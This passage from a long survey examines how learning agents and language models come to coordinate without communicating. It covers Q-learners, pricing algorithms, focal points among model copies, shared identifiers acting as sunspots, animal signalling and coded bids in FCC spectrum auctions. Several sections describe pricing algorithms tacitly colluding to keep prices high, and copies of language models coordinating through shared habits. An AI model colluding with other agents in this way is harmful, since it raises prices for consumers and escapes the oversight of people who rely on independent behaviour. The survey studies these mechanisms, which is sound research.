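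An agent that doesn't remember the last round cannot punish anyone for it. Cooperation among memoryless learners must therefore have another cause.

### How independent estimates become linked

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* offers such a cause, called spontaneous coupling. Its Q-learners play the investment game with just two estimates each, one for investing and one for keeping their money. In the simulations, the exploration rate is 10%, so each agent takes the action it currently rates lower 5% of the time. A typical cycle runs as follows:

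1. Both agents usually invest. Their estimates for investing stay high because the partner is usually investing too. Each occasionally keeps its money and earns 3.8, which gradually raises its estimate for keeping.
2. One agent's estimate for keeping overtakes its estimate for investing, so it stops investing. Its partner now earns only 1.8 from investing and soon stops as well.
3. Both keep their money and earn 2. Each updates its estimate for keeping in 95% of rounds, so that estimate falls quickly. It updates the estimate for investing in only 5% of rounds, so that one stays close to where it was when both were investing.
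4. The estimate for keeping drops below the estimate for investing, and both agents go back to investing at almost the same time.

In the third step, an agent updates its estimate for keeping 19 times as often as its estimate for investing. It ends up comparing what it earns when neither invests with what it used to earn when both did. The relevant comparison is between the two actions when the partner behaves the same way, and there keeping the money always earns 0.2 more. The agents explore independently, but their payoffs depend on both actions, so their errors become correlated.

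The mathematical analysis assumes that the two agents start with identical estimates and that each update is so small that learning becomes a smooth process. Cooperation can then last if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

For g = 1.8, this limit is about 67%. At an exploration rate of 10%, cooperation becomes possible once g exceeds about 1.1, although some starting estimates lead the agents to stop investing for good. When cooperation lasts, the formula implies that agents prefer investing 86% of the time at g = 1.2 and 99% of the time at g = 1.8. The simulations show the same broad pattern, with agents learning to keep their money only when g is low.

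If the agents start with different estimates, the equations are much harder to analyse and can behave chaotically. The estimates still seem to move around a similar point, but this has only been observed, not proved.

The effect disappears when agents update both estimates at the same rate. This happens if, after every round, an agent also updates its estimate for the action it did not take, using the payoff it would have received. When its partner stops investing, both estimates fall together, and keeping the money still looks better. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* proves that a general class of algorithms with equal learning rates learns to avoid dominated actions. This fits the result for regret matching, which also evaluates actions that the agent didn't take. A market operator can likewise remove the effect by giving bidding algorithms enough information to calculate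 what other bids would have earned.

### Collusion that must fail, but slowly

Xu and Zhao (2024) prove in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* that cooperation between memoryless agents must eventually disappear, even though spontaneous coupling suggests that such agents can cooperate most of the time. The paper studies two Q-learners in symmetric games where the agent with the lower price wins the whole market and the loser gets a fixed payoff. Both agents earn more by sharing the market at a high price than at a low one, but from any price above the lowest, at least one price cut is profitable. The investment game is a special case with two actions.

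Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed and let the agents explore forever with the same small probability. In the limit as that probability approaches zero, the agents spend the very long run at the competitive outcome, whatever estimates they started with. If the agents never explore, they can remain at any shared price forever.

These findings are compatible because they concern different limits. The analysis of spontaneous coupling holds the exploration rate fixed and lets the learning steps shrink toward zero, whereas Xu and Zhao hold the learning steps fixed and let the exploration rate shrink toward zero. In real algorithms both quantities are above zero and running time is limited, so it matters how long collusion takes to fail.

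The answer is often a very long time, because Q-learners add a discounted estimate of future earnings to each payoff, which makes them overrate low prices. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a shared high price earns 10 a round, so its estimated value is 100. An agent that tries a low price and earns only 1 values the low price at 1 + 0.9 × 100 = 91. The low price would be worth only 10 if both agents charged it forever.

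These inflated estimates interrupt undercutting. An agent that cuts its price may win the market but earn less than it expected, so it lowers its estimate for that price and eventually returns to a higher price. Each round of price cuts makes the estimates less inflated and brings the agents closer to the competitive outcome. But while prices are high, exploration inflates the estimates again by giving the agents new experience of low prices.

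Xu and Zhao approximate this tug-of-war by a random walk. A walk that cannot go back past its starting point, and that moves forward 55% of the time and back 45%, takes about 156 steps on average to cover 20 places and about 355 to cover 40. A second walk with the probabilities reversed takes about 2,800 and 168,000 steps on average. When both agents explore at random, the simulated learners nearly always resemble the second walk and drift away from the competitive outcome.

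Convergence also takes much longer as the discount factor rises. When the discount factor is high, raising the learning rate first shortens the time to convergence, then lengthens it, and finally shortens it again.

The delay depends heavily on how the agents explore. If at least one agent never explores unprofitable prices, they reach the competitive outcome in a manageable time. If the agents update all their estimates in every round, collusion cannot persist even without exploration, which agrees with the earlier result about equal learning rates.

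### Punishment or unfinished learning

Researchers disagree about why prices are high in these simulations. The algorithms may have learned that undercutting will provoke a price war, or they may have stopped learning before finding out that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and his three co-authors looked at strategies as well as prices because a poorly designed algorithm might charge a high price by mistake.

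The memoryless simulations confirm that high prices do not require punishment, but they do not establish that algorithms with memory make the same mistake. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) and Lambin (2024) challenge the evidence for punishment more directly. In many of the simulations, exploration fades, so an algorithm may keep a strategy only because it no longer tries alternatives. On this view, what looks like punishment may also be left over from unfinished learning.

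Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, respond to this criticism by studying agents that never stop exploring. Two Q-learners with constant learning and exploration rates play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and remember one round. The learners keep changing strategy, so the researchers measure how much time the pair spends cooperating.

An agent with this memory has 16 possible strategies, one for each way of assigning an action to the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Three of them can form an equilibrium when both agents use them:

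- **Always defect:** never cooperate.
- **Grim trigger:** cooperate only if both cooperated in the last round.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift:** cooperate if both did the same thing in the last round.

Meylahn and Schäfer compare how easily chance can move agents out of the win-stay, lose-shift equilibrium and the always-defect equilibrium, two of those described above. A few unusual payoffs may reverse an agent's ranking of its actions if the actions' estimated values are close, but are less likely to if the values are far apart.

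A simplified calculation for the investment game at g = 1.8, ignoring exploration, illustrates this. If both agents always keep their money, an agent that invests once loses only 0.2. If both follow win-stay, lose-shift with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that keeps its money once gains 0.2 but loses 1.6 in the next round, for a net discounted loss of 0.9 × 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.24. Deviating from cooperation is therefore about six times as harmful to the agent as deviating from defection, and it remains more harmful at any discount factor above 0.25.

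Meylahn and Schäfer use this kind of comparison to predict which combinations of payoffs and learning parameters will lead mainly to cooperation. The predictions were quite accurate in simulations, with F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. However, the prediction rule is a heuristic. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, at a low enough learning rate, the agents can keep moving between a large set of strategy pairs, but they only conjecture that the share of time spent in each pair settles to a fixed value. The simulations cover only parameters for which the shares seemed to settle within the time available.

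These results weaken the claim that cooperation among Q-learners depends on exploration fading, and they support the idea that a strategy with punishment can survive continual testing. But they come from a game with two actions and one round of memory, while a pricing algorithm may choose among many prices. They also do not show that the punishments in the earlier pricing simulations were genuine, because those algorithms stopped exploring.

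### What a longer memory changes

*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) examines how the length of memory affects collusion among learners more sophisticated than Q-learners. Each agent forms a belief about how the others respond to recent events and chooses nearly the best reply to it. Unlike a Q-learner, it must know enough about the game to calculate this reply. The agents keep their strategies fixed for a long period while they observe the others' behaviour, perhaps with some noise. They then sometimes test their beliefs against what they saw, and an agent that rejects its belief draws a new one at random.

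An agent whose belief passes the test may still explore by drawing a new belief. It does so with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is the total discounted payoff the agent expects and f is an increasing function, so agents that expect to earn more explore less. Suppose that f(V) is 0.5 for one agent and 0.9 for another. When ξ is 0.01, they explore with probabilities of 10% and 1.6%. When ξ is 0.0001, the probabilities are 1% and 0.025%, so the first agent explores 40 times as often as the second.

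As ξ approaches zero, the least satisfied agent is therefore the most likely to upset an arrangement. Wang and Wu prove that, with suitable settings, the agents spend nearly all their time in approximate equilibria that make the lowest value of f(V) as high as possible. If all agents have the same function f, these equilibria make the worst-off agent as well off as possible.

In repeated games where agents remember a fixed number of recent public observations, lengthening the memory never lowers this minimum if the other learning settings stay the same. One explanation is that agents can ignore the extra observations, so they keep every strategy that a shorter memory allows. They may also gain new strategies that give the worst-off agent more.

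Firms that choose quantities, as in the Cournot example, end up colluding. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe the market accurately enough, and if the learning settings are suitable, every arrangement that survives in the long run gives each firm more than the competitive profit. When the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to an equal share of what a monopolist would earn. In the earlier example, each firm would earn more than 16 and could get arbitrarily close to 18, even though no private signal could raise their profits above 16 in a single play.

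Like Xu and Zhao, Wang and Wu look for the outcomes that survive as random disturbances become rare, but they reach the opposite conclusion about collusion. Wang and Wu's agents have memory, but they also follow a different learning rule and compete in a different kind of market, so comparing the two papers can't show whether memory explains the different conclusions. Wang and Wu's theorem about longer recall does isolate the effect of memory, but only for learners that explore more when they expect to earn less.

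This link between payoffs and exploration also affects how firms share the gains. Wang and Wu find that if one agent's function f makes it explore more than the others at the same payoff, learning can favour equilibria that give it a higher payoff. A firm might therefore gain by choosing an algorithm with such a function.

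## Coordination through shared training among language models

Agents that have never played together may still choose alike because the same training shaped them. Two copies of a language model start out identical, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. When many answers to a question would do equally well, these models often favour the same one.

People can do this too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people who must match without communicating look for a focal point, an option that stands out for reasons unrelated to payoffs. If two people win a prize for both saying heads or both saying tails, they tend to say heads. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers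 match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, but people often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100.

### How often two independent answers match

Suppose a model gives four possible answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If two copies answer independently, both give the favourite with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both give any particular one of the others with probability 0.01. They match with probability

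0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.52.

If two models chose independently and uniformly among the four answers, they would match with probability 0.25. More generally, if both models have the same answer probabilities, the chance of a match is the sum of the squares of those probabilities, which is lowest when all answers are equally likely. A shared preference for any answer therefore raises the match rate.

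The probability that two different models give the same answer is the sum, over all answers, of the product of their probabilities for that answer. If each model gives one of four answers 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, but the two favour different answers, they match only 16% of the time, compared with 25% if both chose uniformly.

Although the copies match 52% of the time, their answers are independent. Someone who knows the model's probabilities can't predict one copy's answer any better after seeing the other's, so the mutual information between the answers is zero. Like the independent mixers described at the start, copies with identical instructions cannot reliably split into one that insists and one that yields.

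A copy of a language model can match its partner more often by reasoning about the partner than by answering out of habit. If it always gives the model's most common answer, it matches a habitual partner 70% of the time and always matches a partner that reasons the same way.

### Habit, deliberate choice and learned convention

Copies of a language model may agree because they share a habit, because each deliberately gives the answer it expects from the other, or because they have learned a convention by interacting. An experimenter can detect a habit by asking the question without rewarding a match. If the answers change when matches are rewarded, the copies are probably choosing deliberately. A learned convention depends on past interactions, so fresh copies should lack it, and groups with different early experiences may end up with different conventions.

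Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, used 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter, to separate habit from deliberate choice. They asked some of their 301 human subjects, all in the United States, only for a valid answer, offered others a reward for matching a partner, and offered the rest a reward for differing from one. Each of 16 language models answered every question 50 times under each of these three instructions, with no memory of its other answers. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

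| Who answered | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of the same model agreed 58% of the time even when matching earned no reward, so their default answers probably account for much of their success at matching. But the reward also changed their answers. When asked for any positive number, the models most often gave 7, and only 5.8% of their answers were 1. When matching was rewarded, 78.8% were 1.

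The instructions also asked the models to "think thoroughly" in both reward conditions but not when any valid answer would do, so some of the rise from 58% to 72% may come from longer thinking. This does not affect the comparison between 72% and 27%, because those instructions differ only in which outcome earns the reward.

The averages also obscure large differences between models. Copies of Claude 4 Sonnet agreed 89% of the time when answering freely but only 79% when trying to match. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 92% or 93% of the time under all three instructions, so their agreement seems to come entirely from shared default answers.

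### Where people and models see different focal points

Aharon and colleagues compared models with about 50 people in Amsterdam and another 50 in Nottingham who had answered similar questions in an earlier experiment. These people chose from short lists, and the models saw each list in several random orders. The score is the match rate multiplied by the number of options, so choosing uniformly at random scores 1 and perfect agreement on a list of five scores 5.

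When trying to match each other's answers to the Nottingham questions, people scored 2.18, a group of Meta's Llama models 2.50, and a group of Qwen models 2.14. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people clearly did better than the models on these questions, but the pooled models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions.

These results are less favourable to models than those of Ballestero and colleagues, who found that models beat people even when paired with a different model. The type of question most likely explains the difference. When asked to name any city, models can give their strongest default answer, but a short list may not include one. Models also tend to choose the first option, which doesn't help them match if the partner sees the list in another order.

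One list offered a choice of winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. The models scored slightly higher, 2.80, when nobody had asked them to match. On another list, people converged on Florida, while the models tended to pick whichever of the five places came first. When the instructions recommended choosing the option most unlike the others, the models settled on Ontario, the only one outside the United States.

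More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often worked through elaborate arguments and then chose the first option. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. When told to think like someone from Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year the city's football club won the league. There is a reason for each choice, but a partner could easily find a reason to choose a different year. People most often chose 2000, at least when picking freely or guessing a partner's choice.

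The instruction to think like a local helped on average. On a list of times of the week, it led models to choose Saturday night almost every time, as most people did when trying to match, and raised their score to 4.74. The models seem to have had information about what people in Nottingham would find salient but did not use it until prompted.

### Two models, two natural conventions

When agents need a code, a preference for one answer is not enough. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies the Cat and Dog game, in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob, on the other side of a wall, must guess which it is. The pair gains 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, and neither choice changes the payoff. She can also remove the wall, which lets Bob guess correctly but deducts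 5, leaving the pair with 5. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

The light is a form of cheap talk, but the players have no agreed code and only one round to use it. If Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability c and always guesses, signalling earns 20c − 10 on average. This beats removing the wall only if c is above 3/4. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling earns nothing on average.

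Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so it coordinated well with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini played Alice and recognised that neither code was inherently better, but decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention and guessed dog, so the pair lost 10. Each model acted as if its partner shared its convention.

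Even copies of the same model often failed to coordinate. Copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 points, while copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and earned nothing or lost points in 53% of games. As Alice, Grok babbled, turning on the light no matter which animal it saw.

When Hayler and colleagues told models that they were playing an identical copy, the results got worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, and turned on the light the rest of the time. Ballestero and colleagues gave models the same information in their naming task and found small average improvements that were not statistically significant. Copies can match on a city if they share a favourite, but in Cat and Dog they need a different signal for each animal and must interpret the signals the same way from the other side of the wall. Believing that their partner thinks alike may have made the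 models too confident that they shared such a code.

Stronger models do not reliably avoid this mistake. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned longer, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall in the original game.

In another game, models wrote programs to play both roles. The programs could match on the lever with the highest payoff, 1.01, or on one labelled with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Either lever is a reasonable focal point, but programs that choose different levers fail to match.

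Hayler and colleagues also gave all the models a written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions. With this rule, the models consistently removed the wall in Cat and Dog and earned 5. The rule lowered scores in a similar game of ten rounds, where partners had time to develop a code. The average fell from 95.8 points to 50 for copies of Grok 4.1 Fast, and from 82.7 to 50 for copies of GPT-5.2.

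### Conventions that come from interaction

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) studies conventions that arise when models interact in a larger group. In each round, two models from the population chose a name from a shared list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they did not. Each model saw a short record of its own recent rounds but had no information about the whole population. The populations still settled on a single name.

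This differs from the naming of cities because the models respond to their own history in the game. They are not trained further during play, so the convention depends on the records in their prompts rather than on updated estimates, as in Q-learning. A fresh copy with an empty record would lack the convention.

Training can still influence which convention emerges. Ashery and colleagues found that a population could strongly favour one name even when individual models showed no preference at first. This could happen if, for example, a model initially chooses two names equally often but abandons one of them more quickly after a mismatch. Testing models one at a time with an empty record would not reveal this bias. Ashery and colleagues also found that a minority that always used another name could lead the rest of the population to adopt it.

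### When agents need to differ

The habits that help copies match make it harder for them to choose differently when they need to. In the four-answer example, copies that match 52% of the time would differ only 48% of the time, compared with 75% if they chose uniformly.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on games with payoff tables and two to ten actions. The models played each game once, without exchanging messages, and each was told in its instructions that the other player was running the same model. A score of 0 corresponds to the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest total payoff, 1 to the best joint outcome and −1 to the worst.

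Most models scored above zero in games that reward matching actions. In games that reward different actions, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5, close to the worst outcome. In the Battle of the Sexes, one of these models, Gemma 4 e4B, scored −0.88, as might happen if each copy chose the action for its own preferred outcome.

The two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that reward different actions. Two copies that mix between two actions in the same way choose different actions at most half the time, so Luna must have used some cue to tell the players apart. The most likely cue is their position in the payoff table, as Player 1 or Player 2.

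Sinishaw and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models can partly use the information that they share an identity. But every model had this information, so the experiment cannot measure its effect. The baseline is also easy to beat in some games. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a model can beat it by going for the highest payoff, regardless of what its partner might do.

The open-weight models did worse in teams of two or three. With two actions per agent, most scored below zero in the game that rewarded teams for making similar choices, and with three actions none of the 11 scored above zero. Sinishaw and colleagues left out the hosted models because of the cost, so it is unclear whether stronger models would also score poorly.

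Ballestero and colleagues investigated why copies of a model fail to give different answers when they try to. They asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies using this method agreed 12% of the time, compared with 27% when they were only told to differ. The models therefore knew enough answers and could vary their choices more than they usually did. Agreement was also lower between different models, and reasoning models agreed less often than others when differing was rewarded. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered agreement only slightly.

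### An identifier that acts as a sunspot

In these experiments, copies given the same prompt make separate random choices, even if they favour the same option. Their choices can also become correlated if all the copies base them on something random in their input. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports this in groups of four copies that each decided whether to participate in an activity. The group's loss was (f − 1/3)², where f is the share that participated. The loss was lowest when exactly one copy participated, but the copies could not communicate to decide which.

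If each copy participates independently with probability 1/3, the average loss is 0.056. Each prompt included an irrelevant field called "agent_id", a long random number. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to convert this number to a fraction between 0 and 1 and participate if the result was below 1/3. When each copy had a different identifier, this worked about as well as independent random choice.

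When all four copies received the same identifier, the same rule usually gave them the same answer. The identifier therefore acted as an unintended public sunspot. The table shows how this affected the groups.

| | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All four chose alike | 91% | 88% |
| Expected if choices were independent | 19% | 22% |
| Average loss | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The groups would have had a lower loss, 0.111, if no copy had participated. Each copy still participated about a third of the time, so an experimenter testing copies one at a time would have seen nothing wrong.

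Without an identifier, copies of GPT-6 Sol all chose alike in 39% of groups, close to the 33% expected from independent choices, so identical prompts do not explain the result. Unlike the learners that followed a coin, these copies had no experience of using the identifier together. They had the same rule from the start and used the shared identifier as the signal.

Distinct identifiers can also raise the loss if they share a structure. Ezaki and colleagues tried a standard format that begins with the time of creation. The resulting numbers were different but all well below 1/3, so more than 90% of copies participated and the loss rose to at least 0.37. The main problem here was a bias towards participating, whereas with the shared random identifier it was correlation between the copies.

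GPT-6 Sol relied less on the shared number when its field was called "record_id" instead of "agent_id", but all four copies still agreed in 59% of groups. When given both a shared record identifier and private agent identifiers, the models mostly used the private ones. Explicitly telling the models to choose randomly and independently reduced agreement, but with a shared agent identifier, all four copies still chose alike in 61% of GPT-6 Sol groups and 69% of Gemini groups.

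Mixing models may not help either. Ballestero and colleagues found that different models were much better than copies at giving different answers, but the models they tested relied on habits that vary between companies. In an exploratory comparison on selected identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models made the same choice more than 90% of the time, compared with 53% expected by chance, because they used similar numerical rules. Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups. Giving each copy its own random number worked reliably. In all 768 answers, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna participated exactly when their number was below 1/3.

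## Whether one stage leads to the next

Sunspots, cheap talk and implicit coordination would be successive stages if following a shared coin flip made it easier for agents to start talking, and talking made it easier for them to later coordinate without talking. Each step has a plausible mechanism, but agents might also skip a step or take the steps in another order.

### Capturing the coin

An agent gains nothing by choosing a signal that everyone ignores, but once others act on a signal, an agent that can set it can influence what they do. A sunspot could therefore become cheap talk if an agent gained control of it and the others still did better by following it.

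Suppose the agents in the Battle of the Sexes have learned to play C on heads and D on tails, and earn 6 each on average. Agent 1 then gains control of the coin. Announcing heads earns it 9 and announcing tails earns it 3, so it soon announces heads every time. Agent 1 plays C after heads, so agent 2 gets 3 from C and nothing from D, and still does best by following. Average payoffs move from (6, 6) to (9, 3).

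Agent 2 could gain by refusing to play C after heads for long enough. Suppose agent 1 estimates its payoff from each announcement, starting at 9 for heads and 3 for tails, with a learning rate of 0.1. If agent 2 answers every heads with D, agent 1 earns nothing, and after 11 rounds its estimate for heads drops below 3 and it switches to tails. Agent 2 gives up 33 in those rounds but then earns 6 more per round than before, so it recovers the loss within six rounds. A Q-learner is very unlikely to discover this. With ε = 0.1, it tries D after heads about once in 20 rounds, gets nothing and goes back to C.

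If agent 1 gained from a mismatch, it would announce heads and play D, and agent 2 would learn to ignore the announcement. Whatever agent 2 learned to infer from the announcement, agent 1 would do better by changing what it did next. Agent 2 might also stop playing. If it could earn 4 elsewhere but had to decide before hearing the announcement, it would keep playing if the coin were fair, which gives it 6 on average, and leave once agent 1 controlled the coin.

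A captured coin gives agent 1 influence, but its announcement is always the same, so it gives agent 2 no information. The announcement becomes informative if agent 1 knows something that changes which outcome it wants. Suppose the opera is closed one day in five, so that C gives neither agent anything on those days, and only agent 1 knows in advance. Agent 1 announces tails on those days, and the average payoffs are 7.8 for agent 1 and 4.2 for agent 2. If they followed a fair coin instead, they would turn up at a closed opera one day in ten and average 5.1 and 5.7. Following the informed agent's announcements raises their total from 10.8 to 12, but agent 2 would still prefer the fair coin.

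### Responses that came before signals

Biologists describe a similar path in animals. A cue is something that animals respond to even though it did not evolve for that purpose. A dog may back away, for example, when another draws back its lips to bite. Once other dogs retreat at the sight, a dog benefits from drawing back its lips even without biting. Natural selection can then turn the movement into a threat display, a process ethologists call ritualisation.

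John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued in 1984 that animals with conflicting interests evolve costly signals through a manipulative arms race, while animals with shared interests evolve "conspiratorial whispers". *Co-operative and competitive signalling* sets out to test this theory with a simple signalling game.

This is good evidence that response can come before deliberate signalling, but not that a sunspot comes first. Bared teeth predict a bite, so a dog gains by heeding them even if no other dog does, whereas a sunspot predicts only the behaviour of others who follow it.

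Simulated learners can start signalling without any earlier habit of response. The urn learners of Argiento and colleagues began with meaningless messages and learned to send and respond to them at the same time. Condorelli and Furlan found that their learners' starting estimates did not affect the results. Neither study compared its learners with others that had first learned to follow a sunspot, so that earlier learning might still help signalling develop faster.

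### Messages that matter only for a while

The step from talk to silent coordination has a better-developed model. In *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, Skyrms (2002) studied how costless signals affect an evolving population that plays the Stag Hunt. Each member sends one of two signals with no prior meaning and can base its action on the signal it receives. Strategies with above-average payoffs become more common.

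In Zollman's *Talking to Neighbors*, two stag hunters earn 15 each and two hare hunters earn 7 each. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. Hare hunters therefore prefer a partner who hunts stag, and Aumann argued that talk should be worthless under this condition. Without signals, stag hunting spreads only if more than half the population already does it.

With signals, 75% of 10,000 random starting populations ended with everyone hunting stag. Another 13% ended with everyone hunting hare, and 11% reached a new mixed state.

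A small chance difference in how people treat a signal can let stag hunting spread when it otherwise would not. Suppose half the population sends signal A and half sends B. When two A-senders meet, each hunts stag with probability 60%, but in every other pairing the probability is 30%. Overall, 37.5% of choices are for stag, which is too few for stag hunting to spread without signals. But when two A-senders meet, stag earns 9 on average and hare earns 7.6, so stag hunting spreads in those meetings.

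Sending A also spreads. An A-sender who hunts stag with other A-senders and hare with everyone else earns 8.15 on average, while a B-sender who always hunts hare earns 7.3. If this continues until everyone sends A and hunts stag, the signal no longer distinguishes one member from another. Skyrms calls the signal's information transient because it changes which equilibrium the population reaches and then disappears.

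In the mixed state, the signals stay informative. Half the population sends A and hunts stag only with B-senders, while the other half sends B and hunts stag only with A-senders. Each member earns 15 in half its meetings and 7 in the rest, or 11 on average. Cutting the channel would remove this population's means of coordination, whereas a population in which everyone hunts stag could keep doing so without signals.

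Players can also come to hunt stag without signals. Zollman describes later simulations in which Skyrms placed players on a grid and had them copy their best-scoring neighbour, and 99% of the starting populations came to hunt stag. But Lee and Valentinyi showed in 2000 that if players on a grid instead choose the best reply to their neighbours' last actions, the probability that hare hunting takes over approaches 1 as the grid grows.

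Zollman then added signals to a grid of 10,000 players who each had eight neighbours and copied the most successful one. On average, more than 99.9% of players ended up hunting stag, but 99% of populations had reached stag hunting without signals, so signals had little room to improve the outcome. They did more to help populations escape from hare hunting. Without signals, stag hunting can spread only if at least six players switch at the same time, whereas with them it is enough for two neighbours to adopt a secret handshake, even at different times.

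### What remains when the signal goes

An experimenter could test the step from cheap talk to implicit coordination by letting agents learn with a message channel, removing it, and comparing them with agents that never had one. The same test works with a sunspot in place of the channel. For simple learners, part of the answer can be calculated.

Suppose the pair that follows the fair coin can no longer see it. The agents have learned two conventions, but not which one to use without the coin. If each agent opens a new table row filled with zeros, nothing it learned from the coin carries over, and the two must wait for a chance match. If each fills the new row with the average of its old rows, they do worse than beginners. Agent 1 then values C at 4.5 and D at 1.5, while agent 2 has the reverse, so each plays the action it values more. Without exploration, they mismatch for 11 rounds, then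 both switch at once and mismatch again.

People may carry over more than this. In the 1993 experiment with the blinking square, subjects in most sessions kept forecasting alternating prices after the real cause of the alternation was gone. But the square stayed on the screen, so the experiment removed only the cause, not the signal.

### Code bidding

The United States government came closer to a removal experiment when it changed the rules of its spectrum auctions. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold radio licences for hundreds of local markets at once, over many rounds, and bidders could see who had bid what. In an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997, they could bid any whole number of dollars above a minimum. The last three digits of a large bid were worth almost nothing, but they could identify a market, because each market had a number of up to three digits.

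*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes a contest between USWest and McLeod for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). McLeod had held the high bid in Waterloo, Iowa, since round 24, at $287,000. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo. McLeod had to pay $345,000 to get it back, and still bid for Rochester again in round 62. Two rounds later, USWest bid $62,378 for another licence that McLeod held, and also raised its own bid for Rochester. McLeod then gave up on Rochester.

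Only the digits were cheap talk. The bid containing them raised McLeod's costs and would have committed USWest to buying the Waterloo licence if McLeod had not bid again. The digits indicated which behaviour the bid was meant to punish.

Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids and found 37 bouts of retaliation. The retaliating firm won the licence it wanted in 12 of the 23 bouts with coded digits and in 7 of the 14 without. The success rates were nearly the same, but the comparison is weak. They looked for coded bids throughout the auction but for uncoded retaliation only after round 40, and they left out some cases where a single uncoded bid had worked immediately. Firms may also have used digits mainly when a bid's meaning would otherwise have been unclear.

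AT&T used a code early in the auction and later retaliated without one. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that it wanted to avoid the FCC's attention. AT&T seems to have moved from talk to silent coordination, but firms did not need to begin with messages, since another bidder, NorthCoast, started five bouts of retaliation without using a code in any of them.

Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence circumstantial, but there are other signs that rivals understood the digits. High Plains, a rival of the bidder Mercury, told the FCC that it had detected a message in Mercury's bids, according to a Department of Justice court filing. High Plains also said that the digits stopped once it stopped bidding in the two markets concerned, as reported in RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine From FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*. Mercury called the digits "gamesmanship". The government sued Mercury and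 two other firms, which settled without admitting or denying guilt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Settles PCS Bid-Rigging Cases* (1998).

The FCC then made bidders choose from a short menu of amounts, which made coded digits impossible. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) still found 136 bouts of apparent retaliation in a 2006 auction under this rule. In one, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for Hawaii. T-Mobile reclaimed Hawaii and, in the same round, made its only bid of the auction for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier held the high bid. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid for Hawaii again.

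In a 2008 auction, the FCC also hid the bidders' identities, and the count fell to 78. That auction had more than twice as many bids, so the rate fell more steeply, from 8.4 bouts per thousand bids to 2.1. Some of the 78 may be coincidences, since a firm that cannot see who outbid it can't easily choose whom to punish. If so, the 2006 count probably includes coincidences too.

Apparent retaliation continued in these auctions after one message channel closed, but this does not show that the earlier messages led to it, because firms were already retaliating without codes in 1996. The bidders, licences and market conditions also changed between auctions, and Bajari and Yeo present their comparison as descriptive.

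### Coordination in other orders

Agents often coordinate without passing through either of the earlier stages. Q-learners can settle on the first actions that happen to match, regret matching needs only the record of play, and pricing algorithms have kept prices high without exchanging messages. Copies of a language model can also name the same city without first exchanging messages, although they are a less pure example because they learned their habits from text that people wrote to communicate.

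One stage does not guarantee the next, either. Cigler and Faltings's agents learned to follow a random integer, but they could not use it to send messages because none of them could set it. The language models that Yao and colleagues tested could discuss their plans at length, but they rarely took turns getting the larger reward.

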